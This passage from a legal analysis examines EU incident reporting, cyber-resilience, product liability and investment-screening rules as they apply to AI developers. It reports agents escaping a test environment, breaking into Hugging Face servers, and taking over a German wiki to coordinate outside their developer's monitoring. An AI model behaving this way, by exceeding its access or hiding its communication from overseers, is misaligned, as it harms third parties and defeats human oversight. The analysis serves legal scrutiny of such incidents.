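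An app containing a model that strangers could easily use to attack hospitals might meet Article 57's conditions, because the Act's definition of an incident is not limited to the product's own systems. This is the best argument for using the Act against a dangerous capability, but it is untested and works only if the developer has put a product on the market. A recall would also do little about weights that customers had already copied.

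### Fines and dates

Breaches of Annex I or of a manufacturer's main duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €250 million. The maximum fine is €10 million or 2% for most other breaches, and €5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information.

Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, including for products already on sale. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, and the Commission's guidance did not change either date, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Products that reach the market before December 2027 have to meet the design requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards.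 This exemption gives little lasting relief to developers of AI apps, who often replace the models.

### The three test cases

In the training case, the Paris developer has supplied nothing, so the Act does not apply to the Swedish run. If it plans to sell the model in an app after December 2027, it should assess now the risk of tampering with the data and weights, because it will need that evidence for the Act. If it plans to offer the model only through a website or API, it will not need the evidence for this Act, even after release.

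In the internal-use case, the unreleased model is not a product, even after the agent's break-in. If the agent got in through a flaw in commercial software, the Act requires the software's maker to fix it. The AI developer has duties only if the break-in exposes a weakness in something it sells, such as an app that relies on the same servers.

In the transfer case, the Act attaches no condition to sending weights abroad:

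- **Copy to the developer's own foreign server:** this is not a supply, as under the AI Act.
- **Licence to a foreign firm:** the supply takes place outside the Union market. If the firm then sells an app containing the model in the Union, that app has to comply.
- **Theft:** weak protection could breach the Act if the thief took the weights through the hosted part of an app on sale in the Union, but not if they came from a separate training cluster.
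- **Remote access for a foreign customer:** an API is not a product, and an app supplied only to customers abroad is not on the Union market.

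## Which incidents must be reported, and by whom

When an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, both that company and the agent's developer may have to report the break-in. Four EU laws may apply, and they differ on which incidents count, how soon they must be reported and to whom.

| Law | Reportable event | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Serious incident | Provider of a systemic-risk model | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for an initial report under the Code of Practice |
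| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Controller of the data | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours where feasible |
| NIS2 | Significant incident | Regulated entity | National cybersecurity response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident affecting a product's security | Manufacturer | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 and 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the notification of an incident |

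### Four thresholds

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system, by malfunctioning or otherwise, directly or indirectly causes one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under Union law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

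The Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined (DLA Piper, 2025). The definition also refers to AI systems, while the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) falls on providers of models. Recital 115 connects the two by referring to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use".

The Act sets no number of days, but the Code of Practice does. Signatories must send a first report within two days for disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, they must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The period for the first report starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it, according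 to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

The Code's five-day category includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, but a cybersecurity breach is not one of the Act's four harms. Signatories have therefore agreed to report some breaches that the Act may not cover.

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to them. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the controller becomes aware of the breach, not when it finishes investigating, and the controller can supply details in stages, as HSF Kramer explains.

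Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption of the entity's services, financial loss to the entity, or considerable damage to other people or companies. For cloud providers and some other digital businesses, Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets more concrete criteria, including a direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, and the theft of the entity's trade secrets.

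The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. They must also report an incident that could undermine a product's protection of important data or functions, or lead to malicious code entering the product or its users' systems.

Of the four laws, only the AI Act limits reporting to incidents that have already caused harm. The other three also cover events that could cause harm, which gives authorities a chance to act before it occurs.

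### The Hugging Face incident under each law

Suppose that OpenAI and Hugging Face had both been in the Union, with NIS2 in force in national law. Hugging Face would probably have had to notify its data protection authority, because the agents had obtained credentials for its messaging platform, where staff names and conversations are personal data. The 72-hour deadline would have started once Hugging Face knew of the breach, even though it did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

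Hugging Face hosts other people's models and datasets, so it is probably a cloud provider under NIS2. If so, it would also have had to give an early warning within 24 hours, because an unknown intruder had taken full control of at least one of its servers and could have disrupted the service.

OpenAI would not have had to report Hugging Face's data breach, because the GDPR puts that duty on the controller whose security failed. Its main reporting duty would have come from the AI Act, but it is doubtful that the incident was serious as the Act defines the term. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. The agents copied data and ran code, which is hard to describe as serious harm to property.

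Unauthorised access to personal data might infringe a fundamental right, but under the Commission's draft guidance an infringement counts as a serious incident only if it significantly interferes with such rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). The guidance covers the reporting duty for high-risk systems, not the one in Article 55, though both duties use the term "serious incident".

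Bastians and Herbosch argue that OpenAI had to report, and their argument is stronger under the Code than under the Act. OpenAI has signed the Code, and a cyberattack by a signatory's model fits the Code's five-day category. OpenAI staff connected their own alert to the intrusion on 20 July, so a first report was due by 25 July. The company did inform the AI Office.

The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act began only in September. HSF Kramer describes a previously unknown flaw in the software that the agents used to escape, a tool for installing software packages. OpenAI later disclosed the flaw to the tool's maker. Had the duties applied in July, the maker would have had to report the flaw only if an AI agent that nobody told to attack counts as a "malicious actor". The Act's purpose favours reporting, since other users of the tool face the same danger whoever found the flaw first.

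If a developer's agent breaks into another organisation's systems, none of the four laws expressly requires the developer to tell that organisation. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. If it had not, the AI Office could have learned of it first.

### Damage to others under NIS2

Because NIS2 covers damage to other people or companies, a developer that is a regulated entity might have to report what its AI agent did on someone else's systems. Article 6(6) defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services on network and information systems, and it does not require those systems to belong to the entity. On this reading, a break-in by the agent that did considerable damage to another company would be significant under Article 23(3)(b).

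The developer's best objection is that Article 23(1) only requires entities to report incidents that have a significant impact "on the provision of their services", and a break-in at another company may leave the developer's API running normally. An authority could reply that paragraph 1 expressly refers to paragraph 3 for the meaning of a significant impact. But on the developer's reading, paragraph 3's wording on damage to others would still apply when a failure of the entity's own service harms its customers, such as a cloud outage that stops a hospital from working.

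The objection is probably right where an agent harms only outsiders. If an authority accepted the wider reading, that reading would apply more readily to a laboratory that NIS2 covers as a research organisation than to a developer that sells API access. This is because the implementing regulation binds only the API seller, and the only harms to outsiders listed in its general criteria are death and considerable damage to health. A court might not treat that list as exhaustive, but the Commission wrote it to specify when an incident is significant.

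An incident on the developer's own systems is a better basis for a duty to report. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, which could make the event an incident at OpenAI regardless of what happened at Hugging Face. If a cluster of 10,000 chips costs €2.50 per chip per hour, shutting it down for a day wastes €600,000, which exceeds the regulation's reporting threshold if it counts as a direct loss. The developer would then have to give an early warning within 24 hours.

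### Changing the facts

If the agents had touched no personal data, the GDPR would not apply and the argument from fundamental rights under the AI Act would be weaker. The victim's NIS2 duty would remain, because it does not depend on personal data.

If the agents had stayed inside the developer's network, the developer would have been the only victim. It might still have had to report the disruption or loss under NIS2, and to report under the GDPR if the agents had gained access to staff records. A serious breach might also have fallen within the Code's five-day category, but probably none of the AI Act's four harms would have occurred.

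If the developer had caught an agent before it left the test environment, probably no report would be compulsory. NIS2 calls an event that could have compromised data or services, but did not, a "near miss", and Article 30 lets organisations report near misses voluntarily. The developer could therefore keep the event to itself, although a near escape from a sealed environment is among the most useful warnings a regulator could get about the next test. If the agent had already taken over part of the developer's own network, that would be an actual incident, and it could be significant enough that the developer had to report it.

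A thief who copied the weights would create the widest set of duties for the developer:

- **AI Act:** a signatory would have to report within five days if the Act covers the model. The Act's own definition may not be met until somebody uses the stolen copy to do harm.
- **GDPR:** if the weights contain personal data, the theft is a personal data breach. The developer must notify the authority unless it can show that the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.
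- **NIS2:** unreleased weights are almost certainly a trade secret, so a cloud provider must report their theft. A research organisation would probably have to report it because of the financial loss, or because the thief could use the model to damage others.
- **Cyber Resilience Act:** the theft matters only if it affects the security of a product, for example because the thief got in through the hosted part of an app.

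### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also taken over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They used the site to communicate with each other and left about 18,000 messages there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The takeover began before the Hugging Face break-in. Two outside researchers discovered the takeover by searching the open web, according to Stan's *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (2026).

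OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had pursued something OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. On 7 September the Commission said it had received an incident report, but its spokesperson would not say when OpenAI had sent it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

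It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The agents stole nothing, and no one has shown measurable harm. The GDPR and the Code's cybersecurity category fit badly because anyone could edit the wiki, so the agents did not have to breach any security to post there. The volunteer-run wiki was not a regulated entity, and the agents did not exploit a flaw in a product. But thousands of agents had found a channel outside their developer's control, and the agents behind the July attack had also coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

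The AI Office had to depend on OpenAI's choice. In the same month, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, which Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* calls "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

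### Proposals for a single portal

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would create one EU entry point, run by ENISA, for incident reports under several laws, including NIS2 and the GDPR. The portal would forward each report to the right authority without changing what NIS2 requires it to contain, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Alston & Bird says the portal would come into use 18 months after the law enters into force, or possibly after two years.

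The Commission also proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting data breaches from 72 hours to 96, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*. Controllers would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, which Taylor Wessing describes as a significant change from the current, relatively low threshold.

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the portal in their joint paper *Digital Omnibus* (2026), arguing that an EU-level entry point would only add complexity. The Council's October position replaces the portal with an entry point in each Member State and an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The current deadlines apply until the institutions agree on the package.

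Either version would mainly help the organisation broken into, which may currently have to report one intrusion to two authorities. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), a paper by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, asked for a portal that also covered the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, with one template and aligned deadlines. That would bring the developer's report and the victim's report into the same system, but it would not make an episode like the German wiki reportable.

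### Whether voluntary disclosure is enough

OpenAI's conduct in July is the best evidence for relying on voluntary disclosure. The company went public a day after linking its agents to the break-in, told the software maker about the flaw, cooperated with Hugging Face and later let METR investigate. HSF Kramer expects some of these steps to become a benchmark for future incidents. Companies can also argue that strict deadlines take engineers away from containing an attack, and that a duty to report whatever they find would discourage them from looking for problems.

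Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, reject this in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They argue that companies that voluntarily report incidents face more scrutiny than those that stay silent. OpenAI's first account also left out details that outsiders needed to judge the danger, such as how secure the test environment was and what instructions the agents had received. The wiki episode supports Arnold and Llerena's argument, since the same company disclosed one incident within a day but kept another quiet for weeks.

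Arnold and Llerena criticise the harm thresholds in American state laws, but their criticism applies to the AI Act too. Regulators often need a report to find out whether an incident was serious, so seriousness is a poor condition for requiring one. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even if no harm resulted. To limit the burden, they suggest a short notice first and a full report once the company has dealt with the incident, and they would let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

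A lower threshold could overwhelm the AI Office's small unit for the most advanced models, because agents constantly misbehave in minor ways. Periodic summaries of minor events, with quick individual reports for escapes and thefts, would be more manageable. Fear of blame is a smaller obstacle to reporting than it may seem, because the Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But a report can lead to questions and an investigation, so companies still have a reason to stay silent when reporting is voluntary.

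## Defect and damage under the revised Product Liability Directive

Reporting harm to an authority does not compensate the people who suffered it. They usually have to sue, and in most claims outside contract they must prove that the other side was at fault. Product liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer whose engineers did careful work is still liable for burns caused by an unsafe kettle.

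The EU has had strict product liability since 1985, but lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles that dispute and replaces the old rules. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, but a correction changed the date, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Member States may not adopt stricter or more lenient rules on matters the directive regulates, unless it allows them to.

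Member states have until 9 December to pass national laws implementing the directive. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven that had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and five with no visible progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, and the law appeared in the federal gazette on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), bringing the total to at least four. The Netherlands and Slovakia had bills in parliament in the summer and may also have finished. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December.

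In the summer Sweden had a draft implementing law and France did not. If France misses the deadline, French courts will have to keep applying the old rules in the Civil Code, interpreting them in line with the directive as far as their wording allows. The Paris developer may gain little from this. The special rules for products in the EU's Rome II regulation depend on where a company marketed the product, so they do not work for an unreleased model. A court would probably apply the general rule instead, which is the law of the country where the damage occurred. Somebody injured in Munich could then rely on the new German law, but somebody injured in Lyon might have to sue the French state for failing to implement the directive.

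### Software, weights and free software

Article 4 defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software. Under Recital 13, this covers AI systems, however customers get the software. A chatbot on a website is therefore a product under the directive, although it is outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

Under the same recital, information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of digital files, such as e-books, or to "the mere source code of software". The Court of Justice had similarly held in 2021 that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. In that case, an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the right time was a few minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction.

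Recital 13 justifies covering software partly because it can cause damage "through its execution", and that reason applies to weights once a program loads them. A developer could argue that a weights file is information, like an e-book, since it contains only numbers. But weights directly determine what a program does, whereas an e-book causes harm only through a person who reads it and acts on it.

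A court may never have to decide whether weights are software. Article 4 defines a component as "any item, whether tangible or intangible" integrated into a product, so the weights inside an agent are a component either way. Under Article 8, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product if the component made the product defective. This rule can also apply to a developer that licenses bare weights to a company that builds an app with them.

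The directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply non-commercially. This exemption should usually cover a university that publishes a model, if open weights count as free software. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, free weights that attract customers to a company's paid hosting are probably a commercial supply. Januschewsky, who builds software for a small Austrian business, tentatively takes the same view of free tools on a company's website. If a company builds the university's model into something it sells, the company, not the university, is liable for the model's defects.

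### An unreleased agent that injures an outsider

Suppose the Paris developer's engineers use an unreleased agent to maintain the company's software. The agent breaks into a hospital's network, the system controlling the drug pumps stops working, and a patient suffers lasting harm. The patient has a claim only if several premises are true.

The agent is a product because it is software. The developer is its manufacturer because Article 4(10) covers anyone who develops a product and, in point (c), anyone who develops one "for their own use".

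The developer must also have put the agent into service, since it never placed it on the market. Article 4(9) defines this as the first use of a product in the Union, in the course of business, before anyone has placed it on the market. The AI Act's definition requires supply, but this one requires only use, and engineers who run the agent at work seem to be using it. The developer can reply that the definition includes the words "whether in return for payment or free of charge", which suggests that one party provides the product to another. It can also point to the examples in recital 26, which are lifts, machinery and medical devices, products that manufacturers mostly make for customers.

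Point (c), which covers products made for the manufacturer's own use, is the best answer to that objection. Anyone who develops a product is already a manufacturer under point (a), so point (c) would add nothing unless own use could lead to liability. Article 11 also exempts a manufacturer that proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If in-house use counted as neither, a company that made something only for itself would always be exempt.

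*Veedfald* (2001), a judgment under the old directive, offers some support. A Danish hospital authority's own pharmacy made a defective fluid for flushing a donated kidney, and the fluid ruined the kidney. The Court held that the authority could not escape liability by arguing that the fluid had never left its control. But the patient had come to the hospital for treatment, unlike an outsider whom an AI agent reaches by accident. The Court also remarked that the old exemption covered uses contrary to the producer's intention, such as use before manufacture was complete.

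This remark helps a developer whose agent had only ever run in a sealed evaluation. The developer can argue that it was still making the agent and never intended the break-out. This is a good argument, because manufacturers test nearly everything, and if every test were a first use, the time limit for claims would start with the earliest prototype. It fails if engineers had used the agent for ordinary work before the accident, because that would have been the first use. The developer must also prove that the exemption applies, and the directive has no equivalent of the AI Act's exclusions for research and development.

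Januschewsky assumes that the revised Directive does not cover tools that a business builds and uses only internally, because the business does not place them on the market. Such tools are indeed not placed on the market, but the Directive also applies to products put into service.

The claim also depends on defect and causation. An injury to a patient is a recognised kind of damage, and Article 5 gives the claim to any natural person, including one who never bought or used the product. The patient therefore probably has a claim if the agent was in everyday use and probably does not if the developer was only testing it, though no court has decided the question.

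### Training runs and transfers

In the training case, nobody has used the model outside its own development, so the developer can argue more confidently that manufacture was not complete. This would hold even if an agent escaped during reinforcement learning and injured somebody.

The variants of the transfer case depend on who brings the model into use in the Union:

- **Copy to the developer's own foreign server:** if only foreign staff use the copy, its first use is not in the Union.
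- **Licence to a foreign firm:** if the firm sells an app containing the model in the Union, the firm and its importer are liable for defects. The developer can argue that it did not itself place the weights on the Union market.
- **Theft:** recital 49 exempts a manufacturer that proves another person made the product leave the manufacturing process against its will. A developer that guarded an unreleased model badly is therefore not liable under the directive for what the thief does with it. An agent that copies its own weights out is not a "person", but the developer could still argue that it never put the model into service.
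- **Remote access for a foreign customer:** the developer has probably not placed the model on the Union market, but the model runs in Sweden, so a court could hold that its first use took place in the Union.

### When software is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect or than the law requires. A warning cannot make an unsafe product safe. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to learn after release, cybersecurity requirements, and interventions by authorities such as recalls.

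Recital 32 comes close to describing an AI agent when it states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. People are entitled to expect that no company's software will attack their hospital, whether or not they have heard of the software. This applies to the agent that entered the hospital's network, even though its developer might argue that it had deliberately removed the agent's safeguards for internal work and that the public could have no expectations of a system it had never seen.

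Deliberate misuse of a released model is a harder case. If a criminal persuades a model to write ransomware, the developer will argue that the model did what its user wanted. Recital 46 describes reasonably foreseeable use partly in terms of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which does not fit extortion. A victim could answer that the developer had added safeguards to prevent this and that they failed. If the court accepted that the failure was a defect, the criminal's part in the harm would not reduce the developer's liability, because Article 13 rules out a reduction for the acts of third parties. To prove a defect, the victim would still need to show more than that the model could do harm or that a better one existed.

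### Proof, disclosure and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. An outsider could hardly do this against a frontier AI developer without access to its records. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain a court order requiring the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. If the product is an AI agent, this could include logs, test results and records of the permissions that engineers gave it, the kind of material METR used to reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in. Courts can also require the developer to compile documents for the case. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can restrict who sees trade secrets.

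Article 10 adds three presumptions, all of which the developer may rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules intended to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that what remains to be proved is likely.

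Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complexity and says a claimant need not explain how an AI system works internally. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". Their wording would help claimants but may go further than the directive allows.

These aids are less useful against the developer of an unreleased model. If the AI Act does not apply to the model, the claimant cannot use a breach of the Act to establish a defect. Article 9 covers only evidence that the developer still has. If the developer deleted its logs after a few weeks, as the GDPR's limit on storage may encourage, the claimant has to persuade the court that proof is excessively difficult. It is therefore unclear whether keeping fewer records leaves a developer worse off.

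### Defects that nobody could have found

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence fails if the defect came from software under the manufacturer's control, including an update or a missing security update. Developers control their hosted models for as long as they run them, so they will rarely be able to use the defence for those models.

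The development-risk defence is more promising. It exempts a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the company itself knew.

Developers of frontier models may struggle to use this defence, even though methods for finding dangerous behaviour are immature. Since the break-ins of summer 2026, a developer can hardly argue that nobody knew agents might escape from tests. It could argue only that no available test would have found the problem in this particular model. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a similar argument about a mineral water bottle that exploded. Manufacturers already knew that reused bottles could explode, so it did not matter that no inspection could have found the flaw in that one. A developer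 whose own unpublished tests had revealed the behaviour would have an even weaker case.

Article 18 lets Member States depart from the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, that Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed, and that Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. A state that wants to keep an existing exception must notify the Commission by 9 December. A new exception must be proportionate, serve the public interest and apply only to specific categories of products, and the state must wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could use this procedure to remove the defence for frontier AI models.

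### Whose losses count

Only natural persons have a claim, and Article 6 limits it to three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that the owner uses exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

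Compensation covers the financial losses that follow from such damage, such as an injured person's lost wages. It also covers pain and suffering where national law does. Under the 1985 rules, claimants had to bear the first €500 of property damage, and Januschewsky notes that the new law removes this threshold.

Recital 24 excludes privacy infringements, discrimination and pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that companies selling AI agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. A data leak is not covered either, because the owner still has the data.

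In the internal-use case, the company whose servers the agent enters therefore cannot recover damages under the directive, however strong its evidence. Hugging Face would have been in the same position.

### A worked disaster

Suppose a developer's agent cuts off a large city's electricity for several days. The outage injures 200 people, whose losses average €100,000 each. Households lose €30 million through frozen pipes, ruined appliances and similar damage, and businesses lose €3 billion in income. Assume that the claimants can prove everything and that the agent was in service.

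| Loss | Amount | Recoverable under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries to 200 people | €20 million | €20 million |
| Damage to household property | €30 million | €30 million |
| Lost business income | €3,000 million | Nothing |
| Total | €3,050 million | €50 million, or 1.6% |

Health and home insurers that had already paid the victims could claim in their place, which would change who received the €50 million but not the amount. The recoverable share depends heavily on the kind of disaster. It would have been a third if businesses had lost only €100 million. A serious cyberattack is likely to resemble the first version more closely, because it can stop a lot of business without physically hurting many people.

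### Further limits in a catastrophe

A disaster that mainly killed people would cause losses that qualify for compensation, but other limits would apply. Suppose 10,000 people died and courts valued each death at €1 million, for a total of €10 billion. The 1985 directive let Member States cap a producer's liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than 70 million ECU (the euro's predecessor). Germany set its cap at €85 million, which would have left €8,500 per death in this example.

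The new directive abolishes that option, and recital 56 rules out financial ceilings in national law. A developer with €2 billion in assets could still pay at most a fifth of the €10 billion. If a liable company is insolvent, Article 8 permits but does not require Member States to compensate the victims through special schemes, preferably without public money.

The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, although EU law requires insurance for every car. Ordinary business policies may not be enough. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release aimed at German insurance brokers, warns of gaps in cover under the new law. The Commission does not have to report on the availability of product liability insurance until December 2030.

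An injured person must sue within three years of when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims expire altogether ten years after the product reached the market or entered service, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Ten years is a long time for a model that its developer hosts and soon replaces, but anyone can keep running published weights after that, and minor updates do not restart the period.

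In a catastrophe, several products and people may contribute to the harm. Companies that are liable for the same damage are each liable for all of it, so a victim can collect everything from the richest company. This rule does not help a victim who cannot show whose product was responsible. If agents from three developers were loose in the same network, and each had a one-in-three chance of having caused the failure, a court might not consider that "likely" enough for a presumption.

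People can claim under the directive only after somebody has suffered damage, so a hospital or resident who learns of a dangerous test cannot use the directive to stop it.

### Whether the prospect of paying deters

Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to take precautions. The developer understands its systems better than any authority does, and it has to consider measures that no regulation mentions. Strict liability does not require anyone to define which capabilities are dangerous. The removal of the liability cap and the prospect of disclosing internal records in court both strengthen the incentive. If a developer's own use of a system counts as putting it into service, the incentive begins before release.

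The directive's incentive to take precautions can be weak, as in the electricity disaster. Suppose that better isolation of the agent costs €1 million a year and reduces the annual chance of the disaster from 2% to 1%. This prevents €30.5 million of expected harm a year (1% of €3.05 billion) but saves the developer only €500,000 of expected liability (1% of €50 million). A developer that considered only the directive would not pay for the better isolation.

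Bankruptcy weakens the incentive further. A company with €2 billion in assets loses the same amount in a €10 billion disaster as in a €2 billion one, so it has no financial reason to prevent the additional harm. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem". Compulsory insurance is one remedy, since insurers can charge careless companies more, but they would have to price disasters that have never happened. A developer that expects to fall behind its competitors within months may also give little weight to lawsuits years away. The doubt about whether tests count also gives developers a reason to describe internal work as testing.

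Real companies have other things to lose, such as customers, investors and the freedom to operate. The directive's incentive works much better for small accidents than for large ones. If an agent injures one person or wipes a family's photographs, the directive covers most of the loss and the developer can afford to pay. The directive probably deters the ordinary carelessness that leads to such accidents, but it adds little to a developer's reasons for preventing a catastrophe.

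### What national law adds

The directive leaves other grounds for compensation in place, including contracts, national rules on fault and the GDPR. A company hacked by an AI agent would normally bring a fault claim and have to prove that the developer was careless, for instance because it left test machines connected to the internet without adequate controls. The 2026 break-ins make carelessness easier to prove, because developers can no longer argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

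National laws differ greatly on business losses. Under Article 1240 of the French Civil Code, anyone whose fault causes damage must compensate for it, including damage to companies and purely financial losses. The main German provision protects life, health, property and similar rights, so a shop that loses sales in a power cut usually has no claim under it. In Sweden, victims outside a contract can generally recover purely financial losses only if someone caused them by committing a crime. If the developer was at fault, businesses might therefore recover much of the €3 billion after a blackout in Lyon, but very little after one in Stockholm.

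People whose personal data an agent has copied may have a separate claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, which also covers non-financial harm such as distress. They have to show that a controller or processor infringed the GDPR. They could sue the developer, and also the hacked company if its security was inadequate.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault inside an AI company. Courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that the provider's fault had caused the harm (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*). Claimants would still have had to prove the fault itself. In 2020 the Parliament had gone much further, asking for strict liability and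 compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI.

The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The US vice president, JD Vance, had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. American pressure may have contributed, but the proposal was already in trouble, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). A spokesperson confirmed the withdrawal in July 2025 (Kroet, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, 2025), and it became official that October.

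The break-ins of 2026 revived the argument. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says members of the Parliament are concerned that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm (Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The Parliament debated the matter on 22 October. Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the governments in the Council for the withdrawal and said the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability (Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Brando Benifei counters, in an interview that Soares cites, that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation.

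Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). New rules also have support beyond the left and outside politics. Stanciuc relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

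Benifei is right that existing laws make the hacked company's case hard to prove, and Kokalari's reply does not address compensation. Reviving the 2022 text would help a company prove the causal link, but losses such as the €3 billion would still fall under national rules that often exclude them. Van Sparrentak's idea goes further, because an act that covered testing would remove the doubt about when an unreleased agent enters service.

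A Member State could also act alone, because the ban on stricter national rules concerns liability for defective products. Recital 9 preserves strict liability on other grounds, such as national laws on operators who work with genetically engineered organisms. Sweden could similarly make whoever operates an autonomous AI agent liable for the harm it causes, including harm to companies and harm during tests, without proof of a defect. The law of the place of damage normally governs such claims, so a developer could not avoid the rule for victims in Sweden by moving its tests to another Member State.

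## Foreign investment in AI developers

Unlike the laws discussed so far, investment screening depends on who owns an AI developer. A government examines a foreign investor's plan to buy into a company and can approve it, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. Screening matters for model weights because a buyer gains control of them along with the company, even if no file leaves Sweden and export law never applies.

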